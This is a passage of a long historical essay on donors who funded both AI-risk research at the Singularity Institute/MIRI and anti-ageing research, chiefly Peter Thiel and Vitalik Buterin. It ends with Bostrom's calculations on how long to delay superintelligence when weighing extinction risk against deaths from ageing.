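*SIAI* was written by an Alcor member who wanted to know whether the institute deserved a donation. The writer had expected the institute to rely on small gifts from enthusiasts, but after reading the filings concluded, "I must have been out to lunch." In 2007, Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave a total of $323,000. Thiel gave 39 per cent of this, and Zahra gave almost as much. Thiel's share of the institute's total income was lower, because other people gave smaller sums.

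A better figure exists for 2010. In February 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011). Thiel's share was therefore between 36 and 50 per cent. The institute's chief operating officer later added that gross receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010, in which case Thiel supplied at most about 40 per cent.

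According to the same interview, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. Thiel's $250,000 would have covered all four salaries, with about $24,000 left over. Without his support, the institute's savings at the end of 2009 would not have lasted a year. It also reported a theft of $118,803 that year, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

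Thiel's name was also useful to the institute. When Karnofsky complained that impressive people spoke at the Summits but rarely endorsed the institute's mission, the staff answered that Thiel was one of their two biggest endorsers. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and still wasn't convinced that the institute had the right team.

These were small sums for Thiel, even if he was the institute's most important donor. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* shows that his foundation made $7.9 million in charitable disbursements in 2013 and $11.2 million in 2014. That winter's $250,000 match was about 3 per cent of the 2013 total.

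### What he said about death and about AI

Thiel's statements about death are those of a committed anti-deathist. The 2006 announcement described his purpose as "the alleviation and eventual reversal of the debilities caused by aging". He was blunter in his own 2009 essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*, which is quoted in a MetaFilter post called *E S O T E R I C*. There he says he stands against confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives and "the ideology of the inevitability of the death ...".

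Thiel's best-known remark on life extension appears in George Packer's 2011 profile of him in *The New Yorker*. He said that the most extreme inequality was probably "between people who are alive and people who are dead" (quoted in Varghese, 2017, *The first men to conquer death will create a new social order*). This is a libertarian's answer to the complaint that only the rich would get the treatments. It is clever but does not really meet the objection, because if only billionaires could afford a therapy, wealth would determine who lived and who died.

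Thiel later said, in remarks that the magazine Reason reprinted approvingly, that he had always had a strong sense that death was "a terrible, terrible thing". He thought most people lapse into some mixture of denial and acceptance, both of which make them passive. "I prefer to fight it," he said. He wanted to turn death "from a fact of life into a problem to be solved".

He spoke quite differently about the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) quotes him as hoping for serious work on making AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile". He praised its staff for doing so much with so little, then gave what sounds like his main reason: "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" He called his support "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". He doesn't mention terror or injustice here. He talks about AI as an investor who has found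 something cheap, whereas he talks about death as something he will face himself.

Extra donations may have had less leverage in 2011 than Thiel believed. Five months before the institute published the quotation, its staff had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, but wanted a slight surplus in case they found a good person to hire. The institute used Thiel's words in its announcement to promote that summer's challenge, but he was not among the people it named as putting up the $125,000.

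### One cause or two?

Yudkowsky saw Friendly AI and ageing research as two ways to end death, and in 2004 he told mourners that they could give to either. Nothing in Thiel's statements suggests that he saw them that way. He funded ageing research because he hated ageing, and he did not mention a cure when he explained why he funded the institute.

Thiel's official biographies list his support for AI research and ageing research separately. One from about 2014, which SMU reproduces, describes him funding the institute's "artificial intelligence research" in one sentence and in another says he "promotes better health" by funding Kenyon's work and the SENS Research Foundation. Philosophy and a campaign against violence come between the two. The separation may mean little, since assistants probably write such biographies and any list has to separate its items. The biography is also evidence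 that Thiel kept giving to ageing research well after the 2006 pledge had run out.

Interviews from the time suggest that life extension and AI-risk work were both part of a broader cause for Thiel, technological progress. Caulfield and Perlroth (2011) report that he blamed almost every problem, from bad schools to wars over resources, on "stalled technological innovation". He often said the world would be much better if it could go back to the 1950s and 1960s and make that era's predictions come true. McCullagh (2011), in *Talking tech with Peter Thiel, investor and philanthropist*, describes him as sure that technology would make the world much better but frustrated at how long it was taking.

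This also explains the rest of his giving. A donor who thinks the future is arriving too slowly has reason to fund both a laboratory that repairs old tissue and the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build new communities on the ocean. A donor whose main concern was death or the danger of AI would have no special reason to fund seasteading. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said one of his worries was that the Singularity might take too long. By then, Yudkowsky considered delay a smaller problem than the danger of AI.

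### An evening at the Palace of Fine Arts

In December 2010, Thiel brought his causes together at "Breakthrough Philanthropy", an event at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. He invited about two hundred wealthy people to hear eight nonprofits describe their work in four minutes each. Michael Vassar spoke for the Singularity Institute and Mike Kope for the SENS Research Foundation. The Santa Fe Institute also sent a speaker, and it lists the other five nonprofits as Foresight, Humanity+ (the new name of the World Transhumanist Association), Singularity University, the Seasteading Institute and the X Prize Foundation. Christine Peterson spoke for Foresight and Ben Goertzel for Humanity+.

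Thiel's foundation offered to match each guest's donations made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* pointed out that a guest who gave the maximum to all eight would give $8,000. If all two hundred guests had done that, Thiel would have paid $1.6 million and each nonprofit would have received $400,000 including his match, which was most of a year's income for the Singularity Institute.

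*Breakthrough Philanthropy* (2010), a guest's post on the blog of Benetech, a nonprofit that makes technology for social causes, describes the pitches as more effective than the writer had expected. Only one "didn't work at all for me: Singularity Institute". Thiel closed by admitting that many philanthropists would find these ideas weird. He distinguished breakthroughs from incremental change, and wanted money for breakthroughs. One listener's opinion is thin evidence, but it agrees with Karnofsky's impression two months later that the institute had trouble convincing people who did not already share its view.

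The opponents of ageing did better that night. Kope announced from the stage that the internet entrepreneur Jason Hope had pledged half a million dollars to the SENS Foundation, according to PR Newswire's *Internet Entrepreneur Jason Hope Pledges Half a Million Dollars to SENS Foundation*. That was as much as Thiel had promised outright in 2006. Kope had the news ready to announce, so Hope had evidently decided before he heard the speeches. The event publicized the pledge but probably did not cause it.

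Thiel's foundation held a second evening on 14 December 2011, at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art. Carboncopies' *Fast Forward with the Thiel Foundation* (2011) lists the SENS Research Foundation and the Singularity Institute among the nonprofits there. Carboncopies, which works on copying brains into computers, was also invited. The two evenings are the clearest cases of one donor presenting life extension and AI risk together to other donors. Thiel presented both causes as examples of bold technology, alongside plans for living at sea.

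### The introduction to DeepMind

Thiel's introduction to Demis Hassabis was probably the most consequential thing he got from the Singularity Institute. In August 2010, shortly before starting a company in London to build a general AI, Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Summit, which Thiel helped pay for. According to an account on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for the company, DeepMind.

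Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel played. By his later account, he opened by talking about chess rather than presenting a business plan. He suggested that chess is such a good game because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move differently. Thiel asked to hear more and went on to invest about $2.25 million.

That investment was larger than all the donations MIRI lists from him. The comparison is slightly unfair, because an investor hopes to get the money back and a donor does not, but it is still some indication of what he wanted. MIRI's staff thought general AI might kill everyone and were working slowly on the theory of how to prevent that. DeepMind's founders also took the danger seriously, but they were hiring engineers to build general AI.

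The institute wanted more time to solve the problem of a machine's goals, but it had helped one of the fastest AI developers find an early investor. Somebody else might have funded DeepMind if Thiel had not, so it would be too strong to say that the Summit created the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the same month that Thiel's $250,000 donation match for MIRI closed.

### Did he think he was funding people to build AI?

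His gifts to MIRI ended within about a year of that. MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014) offered to match $100,000 in donations until 10 January 2015. Given the previous winter, Thiel seems likely to have paid for it, which would make it his last gift to MIRI with a known date. MIRI now lists his foundation as a past contributor. He was still able and willing to give to charity. His foundation disbursed $9.4 million in 2015 and $9.7 million in 2016, about as much as before. In December 2015 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, named him among the people who had pledged to fund it.

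Thiel later said that he thought he was funding people building AI. This was largely true. When he made his first gift, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The 2007 challenge was for a research programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems". A biography of Thiel at Cato Unbound, a libertarian magazine, describes the institute as one that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence" and does not mention the danger. As late as February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a team to build a Friendly AI, a project that might one day cost several million dollars a year.

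He could also fairly complain that nobody at the institute was building it. In the same interview, the staff described papers on decision theory, two books by Yudkowsky on rationality and a programme for visiting fellows. Vassar wanted a panel of experts to make sense of the research on diet and nutrition. The institute's one big software project, the programming language Flare, had ended eight years earlier. A donor impatient for the future would have concluded that DeepMind was more likely to build it.

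But Thiel's account is misleading if it suggests that the worry about danger came later, or that the institute hid it from him. He had himself said he wanted AI to be friendly "rather than hostile", which was the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2001. The staff were also open about what the danger meant for their work. When Karnofsky suggested they prove themselves by selling useful AI products, such as translation software, they replied that spreading knowledge of how to build general AI could work directly against their mission. The plan Thiel funded was both to build general AI and to prevent a disaster, but he seems to have gradually lost sight of the second aim.

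Thiel's explanation also doesn't fit the dates well. He offered the institute $250,000 at the end of 2013, a year after it had sold the Summit and begun to concentrate on mathematical safety research, so its turn away from futurism did not drive him away immediately. Yudkowsky's desire to stop AI can't be the reason either. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky's public campaign for a halt dates to 2023, some eight years after the gifts ended.

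Thiel may have stopped giving simply because his money no longer made as much difference to the institute. He had said that he looked for places where a small amount would make a big difference, and by 2015 the institute was no longer neglected and no longer depended on him for a third or more of its income. This does not explain his hostility to AI-risk work.

### "Someone like Greta or Eliezer"

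On 15 September 2025, Thiel gave the first of four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the great deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. *The Washington Post* obtained recordings and published extracts that October. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes some of Thiel's remarks. He said the Antichrist would have been a Dr. Strangelove, an evil scientist, in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but in the twenty-first is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Greta is the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg.

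Thiel was describing a type of person, and quoting him without the words "someone like" loses that. According to a February article in Fortune (2026), he calls such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist", which makes them followers of the Antichrist rather than the Antichrist himself. He argues that a modern tyrant would not come to power by threatening people. In SpaceDaily's summary, the tyrant would talk constantly about existential risk and call for strong regulation, and frightened people would hand him control.

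Thiel was serious about the theory in the lecture. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he had kept returning to it. He co-wrote an essay on it for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. In March 2026 he repeated the lectures near the Vatican, where Church institutions resisted them, and he then co-wrote a second, sharper essay.

Taken literally, the charge against Yudkowsky is false, because he wants to stop one technology rather than all science. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out the day after the lecture. In an article for *The Atlantic* around that time, quoted by Gizmodo, he asked governments to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty" because present techniques do not give anyone enough control over how a clever AI would turn out. He had also spent years arguing that medicine should keep people healthy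 to 150 and beyond, which would take a great deal of science, and he and Thiel still share the aim of extending life.

Thiel's objection is more serious than the word "Luddite" suggests. Someone would have to enforce a treaty against superintelligence in every country, including those that didn't want it, and he fears what that enforcer would become. Drexler and Max More had distrusted central control long before. Thiel himself was condemning "totalitarian collectives" in 2009, while he was still the institute's leading donor. His view of Yudkowsky changed far more than his view of government, and the most likely reason is that Yudkowsky had moved from asking for donations to asking for a treaty.

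Thiel objects to the consequences of the remedy, but his objection gives no reason to think that the machines are safe. A person could share his dread of a world government and still conclude that Yudkowsky is right about the danger. In 2011 Thiel had at least granted that a hostile AI was possible and worth paying to prevent.

Gizmodo offers a less flattering explanation, that Thiel's Antichrist always turns out to be somebody who threatens his business interests. He does have a lot to lose from strict regulation of technology, so listeners ought to be more careful with his argument. But his complaint that technology was moving too slowly goes back at least to the years when he was paying Yudkowsky's salary, so he did not invent it to protect his recent investments. In the extracts that newspapers published, he attacks people who would halt science. He may also have been thinking of the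 cure for ageing that a halt might delay, but that is a guess.

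## Who else gave to both causes, and how much did their money matter?

In 2014 Thiel's foundation awarded one of its fellowships for gifted young people to Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-Canadian programmer who was building Ethereum, a computing platform with its own cryptocurrency, ether. Ethereum's success made him extremely rich in his early twenties. Buterin has since given MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel did, and he has given even more to ageing research.

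### Buterin's gifts

In December 2017 Buterin gave MIRI ether worth $763,970. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) ranks this as the third-largest single contribution it had received by then, and it made up 31 per cent of the money raised in that winter's fundraiser. Two months later, SENS Research Foundation (2018) announced that he had given it $2.4 million, also in ether. SENS Research Foundation's *Vitalik's $350,000 Donation* records another gift at the end of 2018, and he gave more than $100,000 in 2020.

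He made his largest gifts in May 2021. The makers of several dog-themed joke currencies had sent him half of their coins unasked, apparently expecting him to leave them untouched. He sold many of them for 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million, and gave slightly more ether than that to charity. GiveWell received 13,292 ether, MIRI 1,050 and the Methuselah Foundation 1,000, so GiveWell got more than six times as much as the other two combined.

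MIRI valued its share at $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per ether. At that price, the Methuselah Foundation's 1,000 ether was worth about $4.2 million, though Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation* gives a lower value.

Buterin also sent the Methuselah Foundation 430 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency Dogelon Mars. A news report from the time valued them at $215,000, while a comment on the forum post *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* put his whole gift to the foundation at $330 million. Selling that many tokens would have driven the price down, so it is safer to leave them out. Without them, his gifts to ageing research come to at least $7.0 million.

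The same problem affects his largest gift to AI-risk work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vitalik Buterin*, he gave $665 million in May 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works partly on AI risk. The date suggests this money also came from the joke currencies, in which case the institute may have received much less. But even one per cent of that sum would be more than he has given MIRI in total.

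MIRI lists his total as $5,411,216. When it thanked him in 2021, it said he had already given more than $1 million. Subtracting the gift of that May leaves

$5,411,216 − $4,378,159 = $1,033,057,

so at most about $33,000 can have come later. Buterin has practically stopped giving to MIRI.

### Why he gave

Buterin told the SENS Research Foundation that he had been a fan of de Grey's work since reading *Ending Aging* as a teenager. Dobryukha (2018), in *The Best Thing to Donate Money to is the Fight Against Aging*, asked him why he didn't fund cancer research, as other rich people do. He answered that cancer already had many donors, and that ageing was the root of most serious diseases. He said that curing cancer and heart disease and giving up smoking would add five to eight years to life, while treating ageing itself might add fifty or seventy. He was 24 and in no hurry to try the treatments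 himself, saying he still had a lot of time.

He also disputed the idea that a long life would be boring. He said people now have too little time for all the discoveries and experiences the world offers, and could do far more in five hundred years.

Buterin's reasons for funding MIRI are harder to find. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that AI safety research and research on blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, were both valuable. But he said the benefits of blockchains would not matter "if the world gets blown up by an AI". He named four main recipients of his money: the Against Malaria Foundation; GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people; de Grey's SENS; and MIRI. He called giving "a no-brainer" because the money could help so many people.

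This is the language of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Buterin admired the movement and tried to promote it. He told Dobryukha that he expects people to slow or reverse ageing within thirty to fifty years, partly because AI and biology are both advancing quickly. That is the closest he comes in either interview to arguing that people should make AI safe so that it can cure ageing. He seems to have supported the two causes side by side, as Thiel did, though for more charitable reasons.

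Buterin also told Wiblin that he had trouble telling who in life extension was doing serious work and "who is a joker". He said AI-risk research was sometimes hard to judge too, and that "even MIRI has its fair share of critics". His gifts are therefore good evidence of what he cared about, but not of the quality of either charity's work.

He brought the two causes together at Ethereum's conferences, where de Grey spoke on life extension and AI-safety researchers held workshops. People from the rationalist and effective altruist communities were also trying to influence him. In the forum discussion of his 2021 gifts, one of them says that several members of their investing groups had contacted him, and that he made the gifts less than two days after they began discussing it online. The same commenter isn't sure they made any difference.

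### One good winter

Other donors besides Buterin also gave away cryptocurrency in the winter of 2017–18. MIRI had set its highest target at $1.25 million and raised twice that, 66 per cent of it in cryptocurrency. The SENS Research Foundation had hoped for $250,000. According to Fight Aging!'s *SENS Research Foundation Raises $5 Million, Largely in Cryptocurrency Donations*, the foundation received more than $5 million in ten weeks. Buterin gave almost half of this, and two other donors each gave $1 million in Bitcoin, one of them anonymously.

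Reason, who runs Fight Aging!, thought people who had made their money in cryptocurrency might do more than Thiel, who in his view had "not gone all-in" on ageing. He wrote that most people who get rich do so late in life, after they have come to terms with the world as it is, but cryptocurrency had made people rich while they were still young enough to want to change it.

The theory makes the donors look good, but cryptocurrency prices explain at least as much. Cryptocurrencies peaked that winter and then fell. A year later the SENS Research Foundation raised $771,393, 45 per cent of it from Buterin. Fight Aging!'s *$771,393 Donated to the SENS Research Foundation at the End of 2018* says that the previous year would have been hard to top. Both charities had many supporters who worked with computers, so a cryptocurrency boom would have helped each charity even if no individual had given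 to both.

The largest windfall on the ageing side came in 2021 through Richard Heart, who does not appear among MIRI's named donors. He was launching a cryptocurrency and offered people a chance to earn some of it if they first gave to the SENS Research Foundation. The foundation's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) reports that the campaign raised $26.5 million, almost five times what Buterin has given MIRI. Many of the donors probably wanted the currency, so their gifts are weak evidence of their views on ageing and even weaker evidence of their views on AI.

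### Names on both lists

MIRI publishes the names of donors who have given at least $5,000 and want recognition. The list has about 180 entries and was last updated on 30 April 2026. SENS Research Foundation's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) names the foundation's large and small donors from 2020. The table shows everyone on MIRI's list whose name matches one in that report, plus Thiel and two donors who had other ties to life extension.

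| Donor on MIRI's list | Total for MIRI | Link to life extension |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Gifts to two ageing charities |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Thiel's pledges to ageing research |
| Eric S Rogstad | $120,440 | Perhaps the "ESRogs Fund", SENS donor in 2020 |
| Ivan Bakhtsin | $25,670 | SENS donor in 2020 |
| Martine Rothblatt | $25,000 | Started the Terasem Foundation |
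| Lance Jackson | $22,420 | SENS donor in 2020 and 2021 |
| Andrew Rettek and Sarah Constantin | $10,035 | Constantin helped to start a longevity nonprofit |
| Josh Triplett | $10,000 | SENS donor in 2018 and 2020 |
| Alex Edelman | $6,932 | SENS donor in 2020 |
| James and Darin Douma | $6,430 | Both SENS donors in 2020 |

The two Doumas with the same first names on both lists are almost certainly the same people, but the Lance Jackson match is less certain because there must be many men with that name. Besides donating directly, Josh Triplett joined Reason and a French couple, Christophe and Dominique Cornuejols, at the end of 2018 in putting up a fund to match gifts from new monthly donors to SENS.

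Rothblatt and Constantin are not on the 2020 list of SENS donors. Rothblatt funded her own organisation, so she clearly backed both causes without needing de Grey's charity to do it.

Apart from Thiel, Buterin, Rothblatt and Constantin, the people in the table gave MIRI about $192,000 in total, less than 3 per cent of what Thiel and Buterin gave combined.

Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, has given MIRI $1,631,447, slightly more than Thiel. Jed McCaleb, who developed two cryptocurrency systems, has given $773,137. Neither man is among the named SENS donors for 2020 or 2021. Those lists cover only two years at one charity, so either man may still have given money to fight ageing, but there is no good reason to count them as donors to both causes.

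The SENS Research Foundation thanked nine donors for giving more than $100,000 in 2020. Of these, only Buterin is on MIRI's list. Michael Antonov, a co-founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, gave $1 million to the foundation's campaign that winter and is not on MIRI's list. One of the nine is a community fund that passes on other people's money, so someone else on MIRI's list could have given through it.

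Other records might add a few names. About ten years after the Methuselah Foundation appealed for three hundred donors, 150 people had pledged. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselah 300 Monument is Unveiled*, the foundation honoured them with granite plaques on a hillside in the US Virgin Islands. The table also leaves out people who supported cryonics but not ageing research. For example, the Alcor member who wrote *SIAI—An Examination* decided to give to the Singularity Institute as well. LessWrong's cryonicists probably included many such donors, though few could have given large sums.

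### The money that came through effective altruism

Thiel and Buterin together account for $7,038,216 on MIRI's list. Open Philanthropy accounts for more than twice as much, $15,925,143. It grew out of GiveWell, whose Holden Karnofsky had sceptically questioned the institute's staff in 2011. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

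Open Philanthropy reached AI risk by comparing causes. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why Open Philanthropy then gave $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance after hearing from its other advisers, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the work was so unlike everyone else's.

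This explanation has nothing to do with death or ageing. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest named donor, had also considered de Grey's programme and decided not to fund it. *Why SENS makes sense*, a defence of the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Open Philanthropy rejected it for poor reasons, one of which was that the programme did not match the funder's own list of promising topics.

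The donations on MIRI's list total about $39.8 million. Thiel and Buterin together gave 18 per cent of that, and Open Philanthropy gave 40 per cent. These shares are approximate because MIRI credits donors with the matching funds their gifts attracted. If it also credits the person who paid the match, some dollars are counted twice. Open Philanthropy's grant pages list five grants worth $14.76 million, about $1.2 million less than MIRI's figure. Later grants or matching funds may explain the gap.

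The list also omits anyone who did not ask to be on it. The most important omission is a cryptocurrency investor who donated tokens to MIRI in 2021, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* says the same person had given $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* dates that gift to 2018 and credits the 2017 gift to somebody else. Either way, this donor has given MIRI about as much as Open Philanthropy has, and perhaps more.

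Adding the 2021 gift to the total reduces Thiel and Buterin's share to about 13 per cent and Open Philanthropy's to 29 per cent. But if the anonymous investor also gave money to fight ageing, donors to both causes would have supplied about 41 per cent. An anonymous donor gave the SENS Research Foundation $1 million in the winter of 2017–18, but there is no evidence that it was the same person. The 13 per cent figure is better supported, but it is a minimum.

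### When the shared donors mattered

There is little evidence about who gave to both causes during the institute's first five years. Its first donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, came from the Extropian lists, but that is not evidence that they gave to ageing research.

From 2006 until about 2013, the institute depended on money from Thiel, who gave to both causes. Its tax filings show donations rising steadily from 2006, when large donors first appeared, and Thiel was the largest of them. The staff told Karnofsky in early 2011 that they spent about $500,000 a year, so Thiel's $250,000 covered roughly half. Without him, the institute would have had to dismiss people or quickly find another rich backer.

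By the end of 2017 this was no longer true. Open Philanthropy was aiming to pay about half of MIRI's budget, and its grant of $1.25 million a year implies a budget of about $2.5 million. At that rate, Buterin's first large gift would have covered less than four months of spending. His second was much bigger, but MIRI could have managed without it, having received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before and the anonymous $15.6 million that it announced together with his gift. Thiel's $1.6 million therefore mattered far more to the institute's survival than Buterin's $5.4 million.

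Since 2021 MIRI has depended heavily on donors whose other interests are unknown. Until 2024 it could spend up to $2.5 million a year of the anonymous gift, about as much as its whole budget in 2017, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. In 2026 another anonymous Ethereum investor gave it at least $500,000. Either donor may also have funded research on ageing.

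## If death is an evil, how much AI risk is worth taking to end it sooner?

A donor who hates death and fears AI can fund work on both problems, as Thiel and Buterin did. Whoever decides when to launch a superintelligence has a harder choice, because launching early might kill everyone, but millions more people will die of old age during a long delay. Nick Bostrom has written about this choice for more than twenty years. In 2003 he put safety far ahead of speed, and in 2026 he calculated that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk of extinction. The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because he counted different people's lives in each.

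### The dragon and the last train

Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) is a fairy tale about a dragon that eats ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. People get used to it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and learned men say that dragons naturally eat people and that this gives life its dignity. Eventually engineers design a missile that can pierce the dragon's scales, and after twelve years' work they kill it. The king realises that they could have killed the dragon years earlier and saved millions.

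The dragon stands for ageing. In his commentary on the story, Bostrom reckoned that ageing causes about two thirds of the world's 150,000 deaths a day. That is

100,000 × 365 = 36.5 million deaths a year,

so if the cure takes 25 years instead of 24, the extra year kills more people than lived in Canada at the time. He called the search for a cure "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". Yudkowsky had converted time into deaths in the same way in the letter about his brother.

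The fable is a good answer to people who think death is fine because it is natural, but it makes the decision too easy, since the missile threatens nobody except the dragon. Only one scene comes close to the decision about AI. On the night of the launch, a young man begs the king to stop the last train because his father is on it. The king refuses, because a missing train might alert the dragon and ruin the shot. He lets the passengers die to improve the odds of killing the dragon, and Bostrom doesn't explain how many deaths would be too many.

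### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom had already counted a much larger loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lives of a hundred years, each second of delay in settling it costs about

10²³ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives.

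Bostrom rounded this up to 10¹⁴, and he calculated a far larger number for minds that run on computers. The 150,000 people who die each day are a tiny number by comparison. Taken alone, these figures might seem to support developing civilisation as fast as possible.

He concluded that it should develop as safely as it can. A delay removes a short stretch from the beginning of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. Suppose that the future would last *T* years, all equally valuable, and that humanity has a probability *p* of surviving to enjoy it. The expected value is *pT*. Now suppose that a delay of *D* years raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

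(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *D*) = *pT*, so *D* = 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

If survival is otherwise almost certain, *D* is about a hundredth of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if *T* is only one billion years, adding a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth about ten million years of delay. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent, it is worth nearly twenty million.

It is a big assumption that people who survive the next few centuries would then last a billion years. But even if the figure of ten million years is a hundred thousand times too high, avoiding one percentage point of risk is still worth a century's delay.

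The argument's weak point is that it counts people who don't exist yet. In the last part of the paper, Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, which leaves out people who may never exist. On this view, the riches of the settled galaxy would be irrelevant if nobody now alive could live to see it. But if medicine could keep some people now alive living that long, each would have an enormous amount to gain. They would have reason to avoid extinction and to hurry, since a cure that arrives after their deaths is useless to them.

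A rough calculation shows why this leans towards speed. Suppose 2.5 per cent of people die each year, the rate Bostrom used in 2026. A year's delay then lowers the average person's chance of reaching the good future by about 2.5 percentage points. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of at most 0.01 ÷ 0.025 = 0.4 years, or about five months, compared with ten million years on the impersonal view.

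Bostrom also looked for a way to avoid the choice. In 2002 he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) applied the idea to the order of inventions. Bostrom thought it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence with good motives could protect people from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had also believed this when he wanted to build superintelligence quickly. Differential development appeals to anti-deathists because scientists could rush the cure for ageing and take their time over AI, but that only works if they can find the cure without a superintelligence.

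### Now or never

Bostrom (2026) devoted a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, to the person-affecting view, partly in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban. He compared building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, which sensible people refuse to play. The heart patient might die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation, so refusing is dangerous too.

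His first model has only two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

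(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only twenty years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom allows for life after the launch to be better as well as longer. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

| Life expectancy after launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
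| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Most people who worry about AI put the risk well below 97 per cent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), the AI-safety researcher Geoffrey Irving estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that everyone dies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites lower probabilities of catastrophe, 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, but even if it did, all three men's estimates would be below the limit that applies if superintelligence cures ageing. Irving's is above the limit that applies if people would gain only twenty years. Someone who shares his estimate, and cares only about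 the length of existing lives, should therefore accept the gamble in the first case but refuse it in the second.

Critics focused on the 97 per cent figure. Bostrom answered that he had not called such a risk acceptable, and that the model shows only that launching is better than never launching if life expectancy is all that matters. That reading of the model is fair, but the 97 per cent limit is of little practical use because almost nobody faces a choice between launching now and never launching.

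### How long to wait

The more realistic option is to launch later, after more work on safety. Waiting lowers the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom converts the 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and each year falls by a tenth of what remains.

A year's wait cuts the risk from 50 to 45 per cent, a gain of five percentage points. It also costs the lives of 2.5 per cent of people, who had an even chance of a very long life, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the people who die while waiting lose a better chance. If the risk is *P*, the gain and the loss are equal when

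0.1*P* = 0.025(1 − *P*), so *P* = 20%.

The risk takes nearly nine years to fall that far.

Appendix A of the paper has the exact version. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p*₀ the starting risk and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls, here −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person can expect to live for

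*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁ years.

The first term covers life before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive for the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which waiting stops paying,

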